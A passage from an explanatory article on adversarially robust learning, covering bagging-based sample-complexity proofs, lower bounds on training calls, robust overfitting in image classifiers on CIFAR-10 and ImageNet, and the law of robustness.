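The theorem also improves the bounds for the easier tasks above. It removes the dependence on d for comparison with a larger radius and the factor of ln k for finite perturbation sets, but both improvements require training many models.

### Binomial bagging and the counting proof

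A month later, Hanneke and Shaeiri published a short independent proof of the same rate, using a slightly different algorithm they call binomial bagging. Montasser used AI tools (ChatGPT and Codex) on several of the ideas and proofs, and Hanneke and Shaeiri developed their main ideas in long exchanges with ChatGPT and Fable 5.

Binomial bagging keeps each training example with probability ½ and runs RERM on the examples that remain. The exact version runs RERM on all 2^n subsets of the training set and takes a majority vote over the resulting models. We assume that some model in the class makes no robust errors on the training set, so RERM makes none on any subset it trains on.

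The proof leaves out each example i in turn and runs binomial bagging on the other n − 1 examples. Example i is hard if an adversary can defeat the resulting vote on it. The claim is that q, the number of hard examples, is at most 60v for every training set and every perturbation set.

For each hard example x_i, we fix a perturbation z_i in U(x_i) at which the vote without example i is wrong. We then count subsets in two ways.

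**Many subsets produce models with many errors.** Half of all subsets omit example i, and the vote without example i is taken over the models these subsets produce. That vote is wrong at z_i, so at least half of these models are wrong there. Therefore at least a quarter of all 2^n subsets produce a model that is wrong at z_i. This holds for each of the q hard examples, so the average model is wrong at q/4 or more of the points z_i.

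Therefore, at least 1/16 of the subsets produce a model that is wrong at q/5 or more of these points. If fewer did, the average number of errors would be below q/16 + (15/16)·(q/5) = q/4.

**No single pattern of errors can come from many subsets.** Each model has a pattern of right and wrong answers at the q points. A class of VC dimension v can produce only a limited number of patterns. By Sauer's lemma, a classical result about such classes, the number is at most (eq/v)^v when q is at least v, where e is about 2.718. So among the models with at least q/5 errors, some pattern must come from at least a fraction

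1 / (16·(eq/v)^v)

of all subsets.

But a model that is wrong at z_i cannot have trained on example i, because RERM would have made it right at every point of U(x_i). All the subsets behind this pattern therefore omit the same q/5 or more examples. Only a fraction 2^(−q/5) of all subsets, at most, can do that. Combining the two limits gives

2^(q/5) ≤ 16·(eq/v)^v.

The left side grows exponentially in q, and the right side only as a power of q. At q = 60v, the left side is 4,096^v and the right side is about 16·163^v, so the inequality fails there and for every larger q. Hence q is below 60v.

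When v = 1, assuming there are 60 hard examples leads to a contradiction. At least 1/16 of the subsets would produce models with 12 or more errors. A class with v = 1 has at most 61 patterns on 60 points, so at least 1 in 976 subsets would produce the same pattern with 12 or more errors. Those subsets would all have to omit the same 12 examples, but only 1 subset in 4,096 omits any given 12.

Another way to understand the argument is in terms of information. An error at z_i shows that example i was missing from the subset, so many errors would provide a lot of information about a random subset. A class of small VC dimension has too few patterns to carry that much information.

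The size and shape of U(x) affect the proof only when we choose the points z_i. The dual VC dimension does not appear in the proof. If U(x) contains only x, the same steps prove the ordinary bound, with the same constant of 60.

### From hard examples to error rates

Suppose we draw n + 1 examples, leave out one at random, and train the vote on the other n. The omitted example is statistically equivalent to a fresh one, so the vote has an expected robust error of at most 60v/(n + 1). With v = 10 and 60,000 examples, this bound is about 1%. For large neural networks, v usually exceeds the number of training images, so the bound is vacuous.

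To get a guarantee that holds with high probability, Hanneke and Shaeiri run the procedure on the first t examples for every t from n/4 to n − 1, and take a majority vote over the results. A perturbation that fools the final vote has to fool at least half of the earlier ones, so the final robust error is at most twice their average. A target error of α then takes a number of examples of order

(v + ln(1/δ)) / α.

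A bound that holds for every perturbation set can improve on this one by at most a constant factor. It must also hold when U(x) contains only x, which is ordinary learning, and ordinary learning is known to need that many examples.

The agnostic setting requires a different final step. A majority vote can be wrong on up to twice as many examples as its average member at the points z_i. This does no harm when the error is close to zero, but if the best model in the class has a robust error of 10%, a factor of two would allow 20%. Hanneke and Shaeiri therefore keep the share of models that vote "positive" at each input, and average these shares over votes trained on prefixes between one third and two thirds of the data. They use the last third of the data to choose the cut-off above which the answer is "positive". If R is the lowest robust error in the class, their learner's robust error is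 at most

R + C·( √(R·(v + ln(1/δ))/n) + (v + ln(1/δ))/n )

with probability at least 1 − δ, where C is a fixed constant. When R is 0, only the last term remains and the realisable rate returns. For larger R, the number of examples needed is of order (v + ln(1/δ))/α², which again matches ordinary learning. Montasser also has an agnostic bound, but it contains an extra factor of ln n in the excess error, about 14 for a million examples.

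The table compares the results, ignoring constants, logarithms and the dependence on δ. The last column gives the number of models to train in the realisable setting. For Hanneke and Shaeiri, this number is for a version that samples subsets at random instead of using all 2^n.

| Result | Examples, realisable | Examples, agnostic | Models to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montasser and colleagues, 2019 | v·v*/α | v·v*/α² | n^v |
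| Montasser, 2026 | v/α | v/α² | v* |
| Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026 | v/α | v/α² | n·v* |
| Ordinary learning | v/α | v/α² | 3 |

Ordinary learning can also use a single model, but this adds a logarithmic factor in the worst case. A majority vote of three models is enough to remove that factor.

### What remains costly

The 2026 theorems do not overturn the 2019 impossibility result for proper learners. Proper learners can still succeed on some classes, because those classes always contain a model close to the majority vote. Hanneke and Shaeiri measure this with the projection number, the smallest k ≥ 2 such that, for any collection of models from the class, the class also contains a model that agrees with their majority wherever fewer than 1/k of them dissent. If k is finite, a proper learner can train many models and replace their vote with that single model. It needs on the order of (v·k·ln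 k + ln(1/δ))/α examples. The class with flaws must have an infinite projection number, since no proper learner succeeds on it.

Robust learning can also require many models. Montasser proved that some classes need at least v* calls to RERM, however much data is available. The theorem covers every learner that accesses the class only through RERM, including those that combine the returned models in more complicated ways than voting. For every v and every sample size, there are classes with v* = 2^(v+1) − 1 on which any learner making fewer than v* calls can have a robust error above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3. For v = 10, the minimum is 2,047 calls, compared with three for ordinary learning.

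The construction generalises the class with v = 1 and v* = 3 described earlier, in which at most one model disagrees with the rest on any input. One model, the target, is perfectly robust. For each test example, the adversary can make nearly any other model wrong by choosing an input on which that model disagrees with the rest. The class is so large that a great many models do as well as the target on all the training examples. RERM can return any of these, so two calls will almost certainly both return models other than the target.

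Suppose that the learner has models 1 and 2. The adversary has two inputs available, z₊ for examples with a positive label and z₋ for examples with a negative one:

| Input | Model 1 | Model 2 | Any other model | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₊ | − | + | + | + |
| z₋ | − | + | − | − |

On z₊ only model 1 disagrees with the rest, and on z₋ only model 2 does. The learner's two models give the same pair of answers on both inputs, but the correct answers are opposite. The learner cannot tell the inputs apart by position either, because the input space consists of a huge number of blocks, each with the same inputs in a different random order, and a test example almost always comes from a block the learner has not seen. Any rule the learner applies to the two models' answers is therefore wrong about half the time.

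A third model separates the two inputs, and the majority of the three is correct on both. For larger v, up to 2^v − 1 models may disagree with the rest on an input. The adversary splits the learner's models into two groups of at most that size and has each group disagree with the other on one of the inputs. This works for up to 2·(2^v − 1) models, which is v* − 1. With one more model, one of the groups would be too large.

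This requires more computation but not more data. It is also a worst case over classes, and for linear classifiers a number of calls proportional to v is enough. The calls in bagging do not depend on one another, so a developer could run them in parallel, whereas the boosting in the 2019 learner must train its models in sequence. Each call must still return an exact solution to the RERM problem, which adversarial training only approximates.

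Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, in *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning*, showed how to build a robust learner using only calls to an ordinary, non-robust training method. The number of calls grows with the logarithm of the number of perturbations per example, and they proved that this growth is unavoidable.

### The Gaussian lower bound and the worst case

Hanneke and Shaeiri conclude that requiring robustness does not increase the distribution-free sample complexity of learning. This is compatible with the Gaussian lower bound, because that bound compares robust and standard learning on the same distribution, while a distribution-free rate describes only the hardest distribution for each task.

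Linear classifiers through the origin have v = d. In their hardest distributions, one input lies far out along each of the d axes, and a coin toss decides its label. For any choice of labels, some linear classifier fits them all, and a small attack cannot change its answers if the inputs are far enough out. The label of one input carries no information about the other labels, so a learner that has seen half of the inputs can only guess on the rest and is wrong on about a quarter of the data. It needs on the order of d examples, with or without an adversary.

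At a fixed attack radius and target error, and ignoring logarithms, the numbers of examples for linear classifiers are:

| Distribution | Standard learning | Robust learning |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest one | order d | order d |
| Gaussian data with noise of order d^(1/4) | 1 | order √d |

In the earlier example with d = 100 million, the guarantee for robust learning requires 2,500 examples, far fewer than 100 million. The Gaussian lower bound is therefore well below the distribution-free rate. The distribution-free rate also does not guarantee that robustness needs few extra examples on a particular dataset.

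Robust learning can also need fewer examples than standard learning. In an example from Montasser and colleagues, the adversary can replace any input with any other, so U(x) is the whole input space. The class contains every possible classifier on an infinite input space, so its VC dimension is infinite and standard learning is impossible. Against this adversary, a classifier that uses both labels is wrong on every example, so only "always positive" and "always negative" are worth considering. In the realisable setting all labels must be the same, so one example is enough to choose between the two.

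Under this adversary, if both labels occur, even the best classifier has a robust error equal to the share of the rarer label, so the learner needs little data to match it. The 2026 rates are therefore optimal as guarantees that cover all perturbation sets, but a particular class and perturbation set may need far fewer examples. In 2022, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro introduced a complexity measure for each such pair and conjectured that it is at most a constant times v. Montasser's theorem proves that conjecture, but the exact number of examples each pair needs is still an open problem.

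## Image classifiers: the gap that is measured

The guarantees for VC classes do not show how large the robust gap is for networks trained on photographs, so it has to be measured. On CIFAR-10 the gap has often been tens of percentage points. Part of the gap depends on how long training lasts, and training on generated images has removed a good deal more of it.

### Robust overfitting

When deep networks keep training after they have fitted the training set, their test error usually keeps falling or at least levels off. Adversarial training often leads instead to robust overfitting, in which robust test error rises late in training. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) named this effect in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* and found it on four image datasets.

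In their main CIFAR-10 experiment, they trained a Wide ResNet, a residual network with many filters per layer, for 200 epochs (passes through the data). They cut the learning rate tenfold after epoch 100 and again after epoch 150. The attack took ten gradient steps of size 2/255 within an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, in both training and testing. Robust test error reached its lowest point, 43.2%, shortly after the first cut, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training.

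The table compares the checkpoint with the lowest robust test error and the end of training, for ℓ∞ attacks.

| Dataset and radius | Robust test error, best → end | Standard test error, best → end |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 39.0% → 45.6% | 10.2% → 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 43.2% → 51.4% | 13.9% → 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 71.9% → 78.6% | 47.3% → 45.9% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.7% → 85.5% | 37.0% → 50.5% |

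On the first three datasets, the network got slightly better on clean test images but much worse on attacked ones. Ordinary overfitting would have raised both errors. The result on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, is weaker evidence because Rice and colleagues continued training a model that another group had released, the final robust error fluctuated by about nine points, and standard error rose too. Euclidean attacks of radius 128/255 on CIFAR-10 produced a smaller rise in robust error, from 28.4% to 31.1%.

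Early stopping, which keeps an earlier checkpoint instead of the last one, recovers the 8.2 points lost on CIFAR-10. Choosing the checkpoint by its test error makes the result look better than it is, so Rice and colleagues repeated the experiment on a smaller network and chose the checkpoint using 1,000 held-out training images. The chosen checkpoint had a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint with the lowest robust test error.

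This changed how researchers interpreted earlier progress. Plain adversarial training with early stopping reached a robust error of 42.3%, slightly lower than the 43.4% reported for TRADES with the same architecture and attack. Many had taken the TRADES result as a substantial improvement on plain adversarial training. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end of training, its error rose to 50.6%.

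Both checkpoints use the same data, network and adversary, so the eight-point difference between them comes from the training procedure. Early stopping still leaves most of the error, since the best checkpoint fails on 43% of attacked test images. A strong enough penalty on the weights closed the gap between training and test error, but the robust test error was worse.

### Accuracy and gaps in 2025 and 2026

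*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still describes robust overfitting as a central failure mode of adversarial training. In 2025, Tian and Mao tried a family of training attacks on CIFAR-10 and found gaps above 30 points for nearly all of them. The VGG-19 network discussed earlier had a gap of 59 points in a 2026 study.

The most robust networks do much better. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports 74% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at radius 8/255. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 74.97%, with 95.76% accuracy on clean images, using a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns how they relate.

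Training accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so these test scores limit the gaps. Under AutoAttack, the vision transformer's robust gap is at most 25.0 points, and its standard gap is at most 4.2. For the network of Rice and colleagues, the limit on the robust gap at the end of training was 51.4 points. The robust gap can therefore be far smaller than the early measurements suggested. However, these figures don't show how much of the 25 points is a gap and how much is error that also occurs in training.

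Some of the remaining error may come from the attacked images rather than the network. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people images that AutoAttack had altered to fool their best network. From this small study, they estimated that human accuracy on attacked images is about 90%, because roughly one in ten no longer looks like its original label. Their extrapolation of network accuracy levels off at about the same figure. To score 100%, a network would have to give the original label even for images that people see as something else.

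ImageNet benchmarks mostly report accuracy on validation images, which is not enough to calculate the generalisation gap. *EasyRobust* (2025), a toolkit for training robust vision models, measures robust accuracy using AutoAttack with a radius of 4/255. Its weakest model, an old VGG13 design, has 23.1% robust and 49.1% clean accuracy. A small vision transformer beats a ResNet-50 of similar size by 4.3 points under attack and by 1.3 points on clean images. Architecture therefore matters more for robust accuracy in this comparison, but that could be due to a better fit to the training images as easily as to better generalisation.

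### What an attack can miss

An attack can only underestimate robust error, so every measured gap is the difference between two underestimates and can be too large or too small.

Suppose a network's true robust error is 30% on training images and 55% on test images, a gap of 25 points. Because the network has learned to resist one particular attack on its training images, that attack might find errors on only 10% of them but on 50% of the test images, for a measured gap of 40 points. A very weak attack might find errors on 5% of training images and 15% of test images, for a measured gap of 10 points.

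In an extreme case, a network trained against a single-step attack can learn to resist that attack but remain defenceless against one with several steps, even on its own training images. Rice and colleagues distinguish this "catastrophic overfitting" from robust overfitting, in which test performance worsens under the same attack used in training.

A network can have a small gap without being robust. When Tian and Mao trained against a weaker attack that used plain gradient steps, the gap stayed small whichever attack they measured it with, but the sign attack fooled the network on both training and test images.

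The choice among strong attacks makes less difference for well-tested networks. Bartoldson and colleagues note that accuracy under a 40-step gradient attack tends to be about one point higher than under AutoAttack. But according to *Auto-ART* (2026), a re-evaluation of more than 50 earlier defences with AutoAttack showed that published results had often overstated robustness by more than ten points.

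Papers also tend to use different attacks for different purposes. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026), for instance, reports test accuracy under several attacks, including AutoAttack, but by default measures the gap with a ten-step attack. Subtracting AutoAttack test accuracy from ten-step training accuracy overstates the gap, because the stronger attack lowers only the test accuracy. Measuring the gap soundly requires using the same strong attack on both sets.

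### Changing one factor at a time

Experiments that change a single factor give better clues to the cause of the gap than comparisons between unrelated networks. The table shows four such changes on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, the first from Rice and colleagues and the others from Wu and colleagues.

| Change | Test attack | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best checkpoint instead of last | 10-step gradient | 48.6% → 56.8% | 86.6% → 86.1% |
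| Share of generated images from 0 to 90% | 40-step gradient | 56.9% → 73.8% | 77.2% → 94.4% |
| 6,000 epochs instead of 2,000 | AutoAttack | 71.3% → 72.5% | 94.4% → 94.9% |
| Larger vision transformer | AutoAttack | 71.3% → 72.2% | 94.4% → 94.8% |

The largest gain comes from training on images made by a diffusion model, which generates them by removing noise step by step. Even without real photographs, robust accuracy was 73.6%, nearly 17 points higher than with real photographs alone.

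Clean accuracy also rose by 17 points, so for this architecture the generated images helped ordinary learning just as much. The gain in robust accuracy is therefore not evidence that robustness needs more data than ordinary learning, as in the Gaussian model. The diffusion model had itself learned from CIFAR-10's training images, so the generator and classifier together form one learner that was trained on only the original 50,000 photographs. Given the assumptions about images built into the generator, those photographs must have contained enough information for about 74% robust accuracy, so a shortage of information in the dataset cannot explain why earlier methods stopped at around 57%.

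Repetition may be part of the answer. By the usual count of 50,000 images per epoch, the network in this experiment was trained on 50 million images, counting repeats. Without generated data, each photograph appeared 1,000 times. With only generated data, each image appeared about once, so the network had little opportunity to memorise any of them. Because the experiment changes repetition and variety together, it cannot separate their effects.

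Longer training also stopped being harmful. Wu and colleagues used no early stopping, and their accuracy still rose between 2,000 and 6,000 epochs, so long adversarial training does not always cause robust overfitting. Rice and colleagues had seen a milder improvement when they added 500,000 real photographs with guessed labels. The steady rise in test error largely disappeared, although the error then fluctuated by almost ten points between consecutive epochs. The best checkpoint had an error of 40.2%, compared with 46.7% without the extra photographs.

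**Network size.** Doubling the width of their Wide ResNet reduced the best robust error from 43.2% to 41.8% and the final robust error from 51.4% to 48.8%. The increase in error between the two checkpoints shrank only from 8.2 to 7.0 points. Larger networks are more robust, but a lack of capacity does not seem to cause the increase late in training. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites the same benefit of size on ImageNet.

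Bartoldson and colleagues tried to separate size from data by fitting the test loss of many networks with a formula of the form

loss = A/(number of parameters)^a + B/(number of images)^b + E.

The first term falls as the network grows, the second falls as the dataset grows, and E is what remains when both are unlimited. B and E also depend on the quality of the generated images. The fit implies that matching human accuracy would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations even with perfect data. Almost all of these networks were trained on each image only once, so the formula mostly describes test loss without memorisation. It gives little information about the difference between training and test error in a network trained repeatedly on the same data.

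**Attack radius.** Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 at radii of 2/255, 4/255, 6/255 and 8/255. Robust overfitting was mild at the smallest radius and more severe at larger ones. This links the effect to the adversary but does little to identify the mechanism, because a larger radius makes the training set harder to fit, tends to require larger weights, enlarges the kinks that cause overfitting according to stability theory, and turns more images into poor examples of their labels.

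**Smoothing and the optimiser.** Averaging the weights during training partly relieves robust overfitting, according to *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*. Both record-setting recipes above use weight averaging, so their scores don't isolate its effect. The choice of optimiser can also matter. In the experiment on 250 handwritten digits described earlier, Tsilivis and colleagues found robust overfitting with gradient descent but not with sign descent. Both methods fitted the attacked training images perfectly, so a poorer fit cannot explain the difference.

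### Noisy labels and shared features

One explanation for robust overfitting is label noise. An attacked image of a horse keeps the label "horse" even if the attack has made it look partly like a deer. Dong and colleagues argued in 2022 that a network can fit such noisy labels only by memorising individual images, which lowers the training error but does not help with new images. The noise also increases with the attack radius, in line with the experiments.

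The human study by Bartoldson and colleagues supports the premise. Suppose one attacked image in ten no longer fits its label, in both training and testing. A network that memorises the labels of the affected training images but labels test images as a person would will have a robust gap of about ten points from this alone. Its gap on clean images will be unaffected. However, the 10% figure comes from attacks on one very robust network, and attacks on weaker networks may change images in less meaningful ways.

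Wei and colleagues propose a different mechanism. Some features, such as wheels, occur in several classes (cars and trucks). They help rule out horses and frogs but also raise the score of the wrong vehicle. A network benefits from using these shared features early in training. Once the training loss is low, the network can reduce it further by relying on features unique to one class, and so it discards useful information.

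To test this, they measured how much the network's scores for different classes depend on the same features when it classifies attacked images. The overlap grew until the most robust checkpoint, at epoch 108, and had shrunk considerably by epoch 200. It hardly shrank when the network was trained on soft labels, which spread some probability over related classes. Earlier work had shown that soft labels can raise robust accuracy from about 41% to 48%.

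Soft labels fit both explanations, because they let a network keep using wheels and also describe a half-altered image better than a hard label does. The shrinking overlap might also be a side effect of memorisation rather than its cause. An experiment that replaced the labels on attacked training images with people's labels, without changing the images, would help to separate the two explanations.

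Neither explanation implies that fitting every attacked training image must do harm. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) proves that a two-layer vision transformer's robust training loss can approach zero while its robust test error stays small, if the signal is strong enough relative to the noise and the attack is small enough.

### Network size and the law of robustness

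A network may also be too small to classify all inputs robustly, even if it is large enough to do so on the training set. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) proves that this can happen when the classes are well separated. A moderately large ReLU network can fit n such training examples robustly, but for some distributions, low robust error on fresh data requires a network whose size is exponential in d. This holds even for some distributions that a linear classifier can separate, where standard learning is easy.

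This argument is about what networks can represent, so it does not depend on comparing upper bounds, but it concerns the hardest distributions. If images vary in only k directions, with k far below d, a network of size exponential in k is enough, but nobody knows the right k for photographs. By the same argument, we should expect a gap only while the network can fit the attacked training set. With enough varied data, a network of fixed size would fail on training images as well, and the gap would close while the test error stayed high.

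The law of robustness, which Bubeck and Sellke proved in 2021, concerns the smoothness of a model that fits noisy labels. Smoothness here means a limit s on the slope, so that moving the input by a distance r changes the output by at most s·r. The reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. For many high-dimensional distributions, including Gaussian ones, a smooth function is nearly constant over most inputs. The probability that it departs from its average by a fixed amount is about e^(−d/s²), ignoring constants.
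2. To fit noisy labels, a function has to depart from its average on a large share of the n examples. For a function chosen in advance, the probability of doing so is about e^(−nd/s²).
3. A class with p adjustable parameters contains about e^p distinguishable functions, up to logarithms. One of them is likely to succeed only if p is at least about nd/s².

The slope must therefore be at least of order √(nd/p). With as many parameters as examples, this minimum is of order √d, or about 55 for CIFAR-10. A slope that does not grow with d requires about nd parameters, which is 154 million for CIFAR-10.

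A classifier's output jumps from one label to another, so it has no slope to limit. Von Berg and colleagues proved a version for classifiers that replaces the slope with the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. If a classifier fits its training data better than any classifier in its class can fit the true distribution, this average distance is at most of order √(p/(nd)) when p is at least n and d is large. The average covers fresh inputs, so a network's training images could still lie far from the boundary while fresh images lie close to it, which would produce a robust gap.

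It is hard to say whether this happens on CIFAR-10, because the theorem has unspecified constants and requires data that no classifier in the class can label perfectly. If images vary in fewer directions than they have pixels, d is smaller, and so is the required number of parameters. The networks of Bartoldson and colleagues had between 6 and 316 million parameters, so some were below the 154 million mark and others above it. The widest network of Rice and colleagues had roughly 147 million, judging from how parameters scale with width, and it still showed robust overfitting. This does not contradict the law, which gives only a necessary size, but crossing the threshold evidently does not prevent robust overfitting.

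### A lower bound on the robust gap

Bubeck and Sellke left open how the law of robustness relates to robust generalisation. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, February 2026) connected the two with a lower bound on the gap itself. The bound applies to models with slope at most s that predict a number between −1 and 1, under squared loss and a Euclidean attack of radius ε.

Let σ² be the variance of the noise in the labels, which is the lowest possible test loss. Let t be the model's loss on clean training data. An attack can change the model's output by at most sε, so the robust training loss is at most (√t + sε)². The robust test loss is at least as large as the clean test loss, which is at least σ². Subtracting gives

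robust gap ≥ σ² − (√t + sε)².

A model that fits noisy labels too closely therefore has a robust gap, provided it is smooth enough for the attack to leave its training loss low. For σ² = 0.25, t = 0.01 and s = 1, the bound takes these values:

| Attack radius ε | Robust gap is at least |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 0.21 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 |
| 0.4 | 0 |

The first row, with no attack, is a lower bound on the standard gap. The bound shrinks as the attack gets stronger, because the proof allows the attack to raise the training loss as far as the slope permits but counts no increase in the test loss. The true gap may well widen with ε while the bound falls. The theorem therefore proves that some models must have a robust gap, but not that this gap exceeds the standard one.

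More and colleagues also compare the two complexities for the class of all functions with slope at most s. If f is in this class, its highest value within ε of x is a function of x that also has slope at most s, and so is its lowest value. Both new functions therefore belong to the class. The robust loss of f is the larger of their ordinary losses, so the robust Rademacher complexity is at most twice the standard one at any attack radius.

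For images, the bound on the standard complexity of such a large class shrinks very slowly, as n^(−1/d), which is about 0.996 for CIFAR-10. So although the standard and robust complexities match, either generalisation gap could still be large.

### Voting over adversarially trained networks

The 2026 theorems on bagging suggest testing a majority vote of several networks, each trained adversarially on a random subset of the images. No one appears to have published such a test.

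The gain may not be as large as in the theory. The members would have to fail on different perturbations, but the perturbations that Szegedy and colleagues found could fool networks trained on different data. Each member would also be trained on fewer photographs, and the theoretical guarantee is vacuous for large networks.

A fair test would compare the vote with a single network trained on all the data with the same total budget. It would also have to attack the vote as a whole. A count of votes has no useful gradient for an attack to follow, so a careless evaluation could make the vote look more robust than it is.
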